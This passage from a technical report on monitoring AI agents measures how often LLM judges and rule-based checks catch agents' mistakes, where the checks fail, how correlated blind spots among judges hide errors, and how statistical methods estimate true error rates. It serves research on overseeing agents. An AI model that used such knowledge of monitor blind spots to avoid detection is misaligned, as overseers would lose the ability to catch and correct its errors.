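The two newest models reported a mistake in almost every run. They flagged all ten successful runs by a second agent. Ten runs is a very small sample (eight flags out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%), but the pattern resembles GPT-5.5's on TRAVERSE.

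A flag on a successful run is not always a false alarm, since 44% of the solved software runs that Rahman and colleagues collected contain a mistake. In this sample, however, a human annotator flagged 23 of the 30 failures and only one of the ten successes. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 19 of the failures and none of the successes. It read the same plain pages as the annotator and applied the same rubric, so either the model or the presentation could explain why it flagged fewer runs than the GPT-6 judges.

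### Whole runs, single steps and first mistakes

A judge can reject a flawed run without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5 rejected 82% of the flawed software runs in TRAVERSE but named the right first mistake in only 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for locating the exact step on SWE-bench, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 had the best on Terminal-Bench, at 32.3%. Accepting answers within three steps of the correct one roughly doubles the scores, to 49% for GPT-5.5 in software. On the science runs, which average about ten steps, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time.

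Other tests give similar figures for finding the decisive step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 126 failed runs from Who&When that averaged fewer than nine steps. GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50%. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces how each step depends on earlier ones. It found the decisive step in 46.0% of the short runs in Who&When and 29.1% of the longer, hand-built ones.

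Planted errors make the decisive step look much easier to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small text classifier to find this step. In their November results, it was right in 90.9% of runs with planted errors and 27.1% of runs that had failed naturally. Length explains some of the gap, because the planted set has about six records per run and the natural set about 27. Planted errors may also leave traces in the wording that a classifier can learn.

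AgentProcessBench (Fan and colleagues, March 2026) tests a third task, judging every step. It had 20 models label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The second score is not comparable with the TRAVERSE location scores because it includes runs with no errors.

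Step accuracy is as hard to interpret as F1. On BFCL, the function-calling tasks, human annotators labelled about 77% of steps correct, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 77%. Only three of the 20 models did better. The stronger judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail also leaned towards "correct", especially on neutral steps, which suggests a low d per step. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake are also labelled incorrect, so a judge gets credit for rejecting them even if it missed the mistake itself.

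On the longest quarter of runs in each set, the models' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. Accuracy measured on short runs would therefore be too high for long ones, especially for checks that have to find the first error. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026) also found that its verifiers agreed with people less on how an agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded.

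Training a verifier on labelled runs can help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with step labels. Scout first learned to imitate written analyses that matched the labels, then received rewards for correct verdicts. On flawed runs, the reward is the share of right steps it accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps it rejects, so accepting every step gives a reward of zero. Averaging the two shares would give half the maximum reward for the same behaviour.

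On 258 held-out runs, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the larger models. The test labels followed the same rules as its training labels, so part of its advantage may be that it learned the annotators' conventions. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, success reached 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent. These gains cannot be used to calculate d or f, because a verifier that scores every attempt too low can still rank the best one first.

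Even an accurately labelled step may be a poor place to restart. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the intermediate states of the 47 failed runs and restarted the agent from them, about 330 times per run, to estimate the probability of success before and after each labelled step. The estimate did not fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps. Sixteen restarts on each side of a step are too few to detect a small drop, but only four steps showed a drop of 0.2 or more. The human annotator's labels were little better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested.

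The researchers then compared places to restart. Restarting where the measured chance of success had fallen below that of a fresh start raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a judge's label slightly lowered it, possibly because a coding agent often repairs the mistakes that judges notice. Rolling back to the last accepted state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the label, but the agent has to redo more work.

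### Matching the rate to the check

A test of the finished task requires detection and false-alarm rates measured over whole runs, based on whether each run succeeded or failed. For a check after every step, the rates should come from individual steps that follow sound work. A check after every k steps requires rates for segments that start from an accepted state, which none of the benchmarks above reports.

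Run-level rates overstate f for short segments, because a long run gives a judge more chances to find fault. The clean software runs in TRAVERSE average 36 steps. If GPT-5.5 raised false alarms at a constant, independent rate, an f of 55% per run would mean 2.2% per step, or about 20% for a segment of ten steps. The same conversion for Terminal-Bench gives 5% per step and 40% per segment. These figures are rough because real false alarms probably cluster in runs that look unusual.

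Run-level d may be too high for the same reason, because a judge can reject a flawed run by flagging a harmless step. If GPT-5.5 flags harmless steps as often in flawed software runs as in clean ones, it would reach a d of 82% by flagging the real mistake in only 60% of flawed runs. The 60% rate would be more appropriate for a check on a short segment.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, September 2026) measured how often a judge flags faulty runs without detecting the fault. A script produced 100 correct runs of a customer-service agent, and a program inserted single faults into copies of them. One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. For four of the six fault types, the reply was identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge could not detect the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, exactly as often as it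 flagged the clean originals. Recall counts these flags as detections. Subtracting the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies corrects for this. Over all faults, the judge's recall was 61%, but the difference between the two flag rates was 16 percentage points.

When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, the model caught 86% of faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate f of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the check's precision could then be anywhere from 55% to 100%, so even 100 clean runs are too few to estimate precision well when faults are rare.

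### Checks during a run

The TRAVERSE judges read finished runs. They were instructed to judge each step on the evidence available at the time, but they could still see the failing tests and error messages that came later. In the website run described earlier, the first error message appears at step 23, so a check at step 10 would not have that evidence.

Predictions of failure are much weaker partway through a run than at the end. *Last Step Matters* (August 2026) tested how well five measures of an agent's uncertainty predict failure. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a measure rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one (0.5 is chance). Averaged over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, no measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run or reached 0.70 after 90% of it. The best measure at completion, the agent's stated confidence, reached 0.85.

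*CatchBench* reports an AUROC of 0.79 for a predictor that knew only the size of the record so far, measured a quarter of the way through each run on one set of coding tasks. This result is hard to use because the quarter was based on the run's final length, which nobody knows while the run is in progress. Failed runs in that set were shorter, and the size of the first quarter indicated how long the whole run would be. On customer-service tasks, where size carried little information, no method's AUROC reached 0.70 at any point.

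These studies test whether verifiers can predict that a run will eventually fail, which is harder than detecting that it has already gone wrong. Many runs that later fail contain no mistake at the halfway point, so even a perfect verifier would accept them then. To estimate d for checks during a run, an experimenter should cut labelled runs at the planned checkpoints, hide everything after the cut from the verifier, and count only the mistakes made before it.

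A live verifier can also have an advantage because it can inspect files or the screen for details the record may omit. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent submits claims as it works and receives refutations and counterexamples before it finishes. In November 2026, this raised the number of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks passed from 63 to 73 out of 87. The agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and six only without it. Bad luck or wrong refutations could explain those six, so the totals show a net benefit but are not enough to determine d or f.

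Much of the evidence a verifier needs is already in the run's record. In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the agent's error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A verifier that only reads the record could in principle have caught the errors in that 72%, but it would probably have needed outside information for the other 28%.

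False alarms accumulate when a verifier checks the growing record after every step. If each check has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, a sound run of 30 steps would trigger at least one false alarm 79% of the time. A single threshold chosen on finished runs does not protect against this. *E-valuator* (2025) addresses the problem by applying a sequential hypothesis test, a statistical method for data examined repeatedly, to the verifier's successive scores.

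### Programs as verifiers

A program that compares work with known values rarely raises a false alarm, but it catches only the errors it can represent. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested such a program on financial reports in August 2026. One agent extracted figures from company filings, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a narrative, and a fourth reviewed it. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output for 140 questions, mostly by changing amounts by 15% to 40%, and looked for the errors after each stage without correcting any.

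| Output checked | GPT-4o, no sources | Program with reference figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection clearly depends on where the check is placed. A wrong cost figure is easy to compare with the filing, but a growth rate calculated from it is not. Part of the decline in detection occurs simply because later agents leave some figures out. In a separate experiment with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted figures remained in the final report.

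In that experiment, Singh and Pawar also put a program at each of the three handoffs to mark wrong figures for the next agent to correct. These gates found 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of all 346 planted errors, a total that includes errors earlier gates had already removed. Only 24.6% of the wrong figures remained in the text that the last gate read. The gates found about 78%, 74% and 43% of the wrong figures still present at each handoff. The last gate still does worst, but 43% is a much better estimate of its d than 10.7%, and it weakens the researchers' conclusion that errors in a narrative are nearly impossible to catch.

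With the three gates, 16.2% of the planted errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% when the program ran only at the end. This comparison confounds the timing of the checks with the ability to fix errors, because the final check could only report them.

Singh and Pawar also report a false-positive rate of 0.4%, because one of the gates' 266 interventions was wrong. That rate is 1 − precision rather than f, which is the number of wrong interventions divided by the number of correct figures the gates read. If the gates had read 2,000 correct figures, f would be 0.05%.

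A program tends to catch either all errors of a given type or none. In Mohammadi's tests, a set of eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms on the clean runs. The rules missed invented promises in the reply, because they didn't cover the reply's text, and wrong tool calls that broke no rule. A new rule requiring a fixed order of tools caught all 50 of these wrong tool calls, still without false alarms on the scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed, because a real agent can do the job in a different order. A false-alarm rate f measured on scripted runs can therefore be far too low. Automated tests for software may have the same weakness if they require one particular solution.

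### Checking the same work more than once

If each check detects an error with probability d and misses are independent, k checks will all miss the error with probability (1−d)^k. The three gates' misses were far from independent. The first gate missed 85 of the 346 planted errors, and the two later gates caught only five of those. Together, the gates caught 76.9% of the errors, compared with the 89.4% that their published rates would give if misses were independent. All three gates used the same number-matching program, so if it could not match a figure's format at the first handoff, it was likely to miss that figure again.

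Suppose each error i has its own detection probability dᵢ, and that repeated checks are independent for a given error. The share of errors that all k checks miss is then

average of (1−dᵢ)^k

If a verifier catches error i with probability dᵢ, the chance that k independent checks all miss a randomly chosen error is the average of (1−dᵢ)^k. This is never smaller than (1−d)^k, where d is the average of the dᵢ, and the two are equal only if every error is equally easy to catch or k = 1. For example, a verifier that catches three quarters of errors with probability 0.98 and the rest with probability 0.26 has d = 0.8.

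| Checks | Errors missed if all are equally easy to catch | Errors missed with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.5% |

After one miss, the second check misses the same error 69% of the time. In general, this chance is (1−d) + V/(1−d), where V is the variance of dᵢ across errors. The formula for an agent's retries in hard states has the same form. Experimenters can estimate V the same way, by running the verifier several times on each labelled error.

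Repeating a check also raises the false-alarm rate if a single rejection sends the work back. If each check has a false-alarm rate f of 10% and the checks err independently, three checks reject 27% of correct work. The true figure may be lower, because correct work that looks suspicious will often fail every check. An agent that produces such work can retry many times without passing.

The invented promises in Mohammadi's study are an extreme mixture of easy and hard faults to detect. The step-by-step judge flagged one of the four promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. Its d for this type of fault was 18%, which three independent checks would raise to 45%. If each of those 42 runs had a one-in-42 chance of being flagged per check, three checks would catch only 22% of all the invented promises. Mohammadi's majority vote over three samples caught 16% of them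 and brought no measurable gain overall.

Repeating a check adds little when the model gives consistent answers, although consistency doesn't show that the answers are right. Shen and colleagues asked models three times to identify the first mistake in each of 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times on 19 of the runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (September 2026), a single pass by Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the majority of three passes on 95.5% of labels.

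Using a different model helps more, though less than it would if the models' misses were independent. Singh and Pawar had several models look for the 346 planted figures in the first agent's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and Qwen 3.5-397B missed 45. With independent misses, about 12 figures would have escaped both models, but 30 did, so adding Gemini to Qwen raised detection from 87% to 91%, not to 96%. For every model, dollar amounts were often harder to catch than percentages, because a cost that is 15% too high can look plausible unless it is checked against the filing.

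Larger panels of judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026) found that nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found that ten agreeing judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Both studies used short texts instead of agent runs, so the exact numbers may not apply to agents.

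A second verifier is most likely to catch errors the first one missed if it uses different evidence, as when a test suite is added to a model that reads the code. Users can measure the benefit by running both verifiers on the same labelled errors and counting how many both miss. Multiplying two published miss rates usually underestimates the share of errors that both miss.

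## Estimating rates when no label is certain

Deployed runs seldom come with trusted labels. An operator may have a judge's verdict on every run but no record of which runs contained a mistake. The flagged runs include both correct detections and false alarms, so the share flagged can be far from the share that contain a mistake. Several statistical methods correct for this, and they differ in how many hand labels they need and what they assume about the judge.

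### Correcting the flagged share

Let p be the share of runs that contain a mistake. The judge flags a share d of those runs and a share f of the others, so the total flagged share is

r = pd + (1−p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(d − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

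Suppose the judge is GPT-5.5, with the d of 0.82 and f of 0.548 calculated earlier from the TRAVERSE software runs. If it flags 60% of the deployed runs, the corrected estimate of the true rate is 19%, and if it flags 62%, the estimate is about 26%. The judge would flag 54.8% of runs even if the agent never erred, so the estimate depends entirely on the few percentage points above that level, and dividing by d − f multiplies any change in r by almost four. With the run lengths of the TRAVERSE software benchmark, the two estimates correspond to fresh error rates of about 0.6% and 0.8% per step.

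An interval for p has to include the uncertainty in d and f as well as in r. Lee and colleagues base theirs on this formula:

variance of p = [r(1−r)/n + p²d(1−d)/W + (1−p)²f(1−f)/R] / (d−f)²

n is the number of deployed runs the judge read, and W and R are the numbers of flawed and sound runs in the labelled set. With n = 1,000, r = 60% and the 306 flawed and 294 sound TRAVERSE runs, the 95% interval is 0% to 40%. Treating d and f as exact would give 8% to 30%, which is too narrow. Judging more runs would help little, since even an unlimited number would leave an interval of 2% to 36%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from f, so labelling more sound runs would narrow the interval most.

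When the labelled set is small, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of the judge's rates. In simulations with d = 0.7, f = 0.1 and 200 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained it, except at a few true rates. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

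Simulation can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new values for the judge's two rates and applied the correction again. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) instead drew all three rates from Beta distributions, a method that also works if the judge made no mistakes on the labelled set. A judge that catches 20 of 20 labelled errors has an estimated d of 100%, but its true d could be as low as 83%.

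If the labelled set contains several runs of the same task, the simulation should resample whole tasks. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question, so eight such answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Human labels can be wrong too, and the same correction applies to them. Labelling errors distort the measured share of flawed runs most, proportionally, when flawed runs are rare. If annotators find 95% of flawed runs and wrongly mark 5% of sound ones as flawed, a measured share of 45% corresponds to a true share of 44%, but a measured share of 10% corresponds to a true share of only 5.6%.

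### When d and f do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge has the same d and f on the deployed runs as on the labelled ones. Its main advantage is that the share of flawed runs may differ between the two sets. But if GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate on the deployed runs were 58% instead of 54.8%, a flagged share of 60% would imply a true rate of 8% rather than 19%. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, the true rate would be 31%.

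*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong when the rates come from a different model's answers. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen (d − f was 0.38) than Gemma (0.09), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same values of d and f put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate values for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

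Fiedler recommends reporting d − f for each model with an interval, and drawing weaker conclusions if it is small or differs between models. The value of 0.27 in the GPT-5.5 example is small by this standard. Fiedler's simulations fixed d − f at 0.3 for one model. The shared correction became less accurate than the raw verdicts once the other model's d − f was 0.3 higher.

A negative estimate of p is a clear sign that something is wrong, because the judge flagged fewer runs than its supposed false-alarm rate alone would produce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's two rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

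### Adding a small hand-labelled sample

The 600 TRAVERSE labels left a margin of about 20 percentage points in the GPT-5.5 example. Labelling 600 randomly chosen deployed runs instead would have given the true rate to within about three points, without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when calibrating a judge is a better use of labels than estimating the rate from them directly. If the judge is equally accurate on flawed and sound runs, its accuracy has to exceed about 85% when half the runs are flawed, and 89% when 19% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

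Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of evidence. The judge reads all the deployed runs, and people label a random sample of them. The sample shows by how much the judge overcounts mistakes, and the method subtracts that amount from the flagged share:

p = flagged share of all runs − (flagged share of the sample − flawed share of the sample)

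Suppose the judge flags 60% of 10,000 runs. In a random sample of 200, it flags 123 (61.5%), while people find mistakes in 40 (20%). The judge overcounts by 41.5 points in the sample, so the estimated error rate for all the runs is 60 − 41.5 = 18.5%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is and whatever its errors depend on, because a random sample has the same overcount on average as the full set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size and has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

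The judge's verdicts can still add noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the verdicts a weight λ:

p = flawed share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of all runs − flagged share of the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.18, which gives 19.7%. The following margins apply to a true rate of 19%, 200 random hand labels and an unlimited number of verdicts:

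| Method | 95% margin, d = 0.82 and f = 0.548 | 95% margin, d = 0.95 and f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±5.4 points | ±5.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, d and f from the same labels | ±24 points | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.7 points | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points | ±2.9 points |

GPT-5.5's verdicts would add almost nothing to the hand labels, while the better judge's would improve the estimate more than tripling the number of labels would. The better judge is also far more accurate than the agent. This matters because when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a 2025 proof of this limit by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt.

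Users of this method are most likely to make mistakes when choosing the sample. Companies tend to review runs that a judge has flagged or a customer has complained about, and the judge may overcount by a very different amount in those runs than in the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications assume that what gets labelled does not depend on earlier results, although newer versions allow it to.

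An old benchmark can't replace the random sample either. In the TRAVERSE software runs, 51% contain a mistake and GPT-5.5 flags 68.7%, an overcount of 17.7 points. Subtracting that overcount from a flagged share of 60% would give an estimated error rate of 42%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 19% from the same benchmark. The two differ because the overcount changes with the share of flawed runs, even if d and f stay the same.

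### Counting the errors that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Two reviewers take the place of the two catches.

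Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a set of runs and reviewer B finds 15, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 20 errors, or 60%. If B is equally likely to find any error, B's 15 finds are 60% of the total, so there are 25 errors. In general,

total = (errors found by A × errors found by B)/errors found by both

Together the reviewers found 23 errors, so an estimated two remain unseen. The same counts give an estimate of each reviewer's detection probability, 12/15 = 80% for A and 60% for B, without a list of the true errors.

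With so few errors, the estimate is imprecise. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the method to count items that two text classifiers had picked out. It gives a version with less bias in small samples and a formula for its variance. Here, that version gives an estimate of 24.8 errors, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 28. Since the reviewers have already found 23, the interval implies that between zero and five remain.

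False alarms inflate the estimate. If each reviewer also reports five false alarms that the other does not, the formula gives 25 × 20/12, or about 42. Someone therefore has to check every reported error, but nobody has to search the rest of the runs.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose the runs also contain ten errors that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because the evidence against them is not in the record. The counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 25 errors with two unseen, while the truth is 35 with 12 unseen. Milder dependence also makes the estimate too low. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and compared which ones six AI reviewing systems caught. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For 200 errors and two reviewers who each find half of them, those correlations would have these effects:

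| Correlation | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated unseen | Truly unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 140 | 27 | 60 |
| 0.54 | 77 | 123 | 7 | 77 |

As the correlation rises, more errors go unseen but the estimate of unseen errors falls. The same problem occurred with real judges on Singh and Pawar's financial reports, which contained 346 planted wrong figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 251 and Qwen 3.5-397B found 301, with 236 in common. Capture–recapture would estimate the total at 320. The two models had found 316 between them, so an operator would conclude that about four remained, when the real number was 30.

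Human inspectors share blind spots as well. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested six estimators on inspections of documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a "jackknife" estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but its median error with three inspectors was still −27%. It also can't account for defects that no inspector could find.

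### Estimating the judges' own error rates

Latent-class methods use every verdict, including acceptances, whereas capture–recapture uses only the errors that reviewers report. These methods treat each run's true label as a hidden variable and estimate the share of flawed runs, along with each judge's d and f, by finding the values that best explain the pattern of agreement.

Dawid and Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It starts by taking the majority verdict on each run as a provisional label, then calculates every judge's d and f against those labels. Next it uses these rates to calculate the probability that each run is flawed. Suppose 20% of runs are flawed and each of three judges has d = 0.8 and f = 0.1. If two judges flag a run and the third accepts it, the probability of a mistake is

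(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 78%

The method then recalculates d, f and the share of flawed runs, using these probabilities in place of the provisional labels. It repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing.

Estimating the rates requires at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two judges produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers. The five unknowns are each judge's d and f and the share of flawed runs. Three judges provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two judges can suffice if they read two groups of runs with different shares of flawed runs, such as easy and hard tasks. The two groups provide six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each judge has the same d and f in both.

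Even then, the data can't show which hidden class is the flawed one, because swapping the labels "flawed" and "sound" explains the verdicts equally well. The user therefore has to assume that judges flag flawed runs more often than sound ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that three verdicts from a single model can also be enough if the repeated verdicts on a run are independent. Because a model tends to repeat its misses, the paper extends the method to correlated repeats.

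All the basic versions assume that judges err independently on a given run. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are flawed, but 60 of the 200 look sound to all three judges. The verdicts on those 60 follow the same pattern as those on sound runs, so the method counts them as sound and estimates that 14% of runs are flawed instead of 20%. If each judge catches 90% of the other 140 flawed runs, the method also estimates d at 90%, when the true figure is 63%. The model fits the data perfectly, so no statistical test could expose the error. Shared false alarms can make the estimated share of flawed runs too high, so it is not a reliable lower bound.

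More flexible models allow for some dependence. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) describes two such models from medicine, which require at least three tests. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between language-model judges directly, on the grounds that overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts make them fail in the same ways. These models need more data to estimate the extra links, and they cannot detect mistakes that every judge misses.

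### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

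Shared errors of this kind also affect d. In the study by Kim and colleagues, judges marked a wrong answer correct when they would have given the same answer themselves, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. A judge's d can be lower on an agent built on a related model than on the agents in a benchmark, which is another reason to calibrate each pair of judge and agent separately.

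In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the most strongly correlated pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. The Dawid–Skene method labelled 70.7% of items correctly in the main test, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority.

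Studies of AI reviewers often report the overlap between two reviews, which is the share of their combined findings that appear in both. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. A second model therefore adds more new findings than a second review by the same model. These figures do not show that the models' misses are independent, because two independent reviewers that each find half the errors would have an overlap of 33%, and correlated reviewers that find fewer errors could have the same overlap.

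People may be a better source of independent verdicts. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers, though some of that difference may come from what each considers worth flagging.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Labels needed | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | A set of flawed and sound runs, which can come from a benchmark | The judge has the same d and f on the deployed runs |
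| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of the deployed runs | The sample is truly random |
| Capture–recapture | Confirmation of each reported error | Reviewers miss errors independently |
| Dawid–Skene | None, with three or more judges | Judges err independently on a given run |
| Hui–Walter | None, with two judges and two groups of runs | Judges err independently, with the same d and f in both groups |

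An operator who can label 200 random runs should do that first, because blind spots that the models share do not bias the result. The operator can also use the labels to check the judge's d and f in deployment. However, if the true rate is 19%, only about 38 of the 200 runs would be flawed, so an estimated d of 82% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

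## What a check costs in tokens, time and money

Zhao and colleagues measured their check cost of c = 0.874 for GPT-6 Astra by counting tokens. Operators can also measure time or money, but they have to decide what to include. A verifier reads some of the agent's work, writes a verdict and keeps the agent waiting, and a false alarm makes the agent repeat correct work. These costs vary differently with the spacing of checks, so a value of c measured on one schedule can be wrong for another.

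### Metering a single check

Companies that sell access to language models usually set separate prices for new input, cached input (text they have recently processed and kept) and output. A check therefore costs

new tokens read × input price + cached tokens read × cached price + tokens written × output price

The provider's usage records give the token counts for each call, and the tokens written include any reasoning before the verdict. In money, c is the average cost of a check divided by the average cost of an agent step, with both priced the same way.

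Operators who run their own models pay for hardware instead. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, estimate the cost of a call as

price per GPU-hour × GPUs × tokens / (maximum tokens per hour × average utilization)

The eight-GPU server cost $13.60 an hour, so the four GPUs that ran the largest verifier cost $6.80. Halving the GPUs' utilization doubles the cost per token, so a verifier that sits idle between checks can be expensive even if each check is short.

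Measuring a check's delay requires timestamps. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) timed a verifier for customer-service agents. Before any tool call that changes data, such as a booking, the verifier reads the conversation and the company's policy, then either lets the call through or blocks it and returns a message about what is missing. The researchers measured the time from the agent's call to its result. Blocked calls produce no result, so the median delays cover only the calls that passed. Dividing the delay by the average duration of an agent step gives c in time.

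Rework is the number of steps the agent takes after a false alarm to get back to where it was. If the agent needs only a short repair of r steps, regardless of segment length, each check of sound work adds about f × r steps, which the operator can include in c. If the agent has to redo the whole segment after a rejection, a sound segment needs 1/(1−f) attempts on average. When f is the same at every segment length, these repeats multiply the total cost by the same factor at every interval, so the best interval doesn't change. Adding this rework to c as well would count it twice.

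False alarms change the best interval if they become more likely as segments get longer. Suppose a verifier catches every real error but also wrongly flags each correct step with probability φ, independently. A segment then passes with probability ((1−ε)(1−φ))^k, so false alarms have the same effect on cost as extra errors, and the placement formula still holds if ε is replaced by 1 − (1−ε)(1−φ). With ε = 1.6%, c = 4 and GPT-5.5's rough false-alarm rate of 2.2% per step in software, the best interval falls from about 14 steps to about 8.

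### Fixed and proportional costs

Suppose a check costs a fixed amount v, for its instructions and verdict, plus η for each step it reads, both in units of one agent step. An attempt at a segment of k steps then costs k + v + ηk. Multiplying by the expected number of attempts and dividing by k gives the cost per finished step:

(1 + η + v/k)(1−ε)^(−k) = (1+η) × [1 + (v/(1+η))/k] × (1−ε)^(−k)

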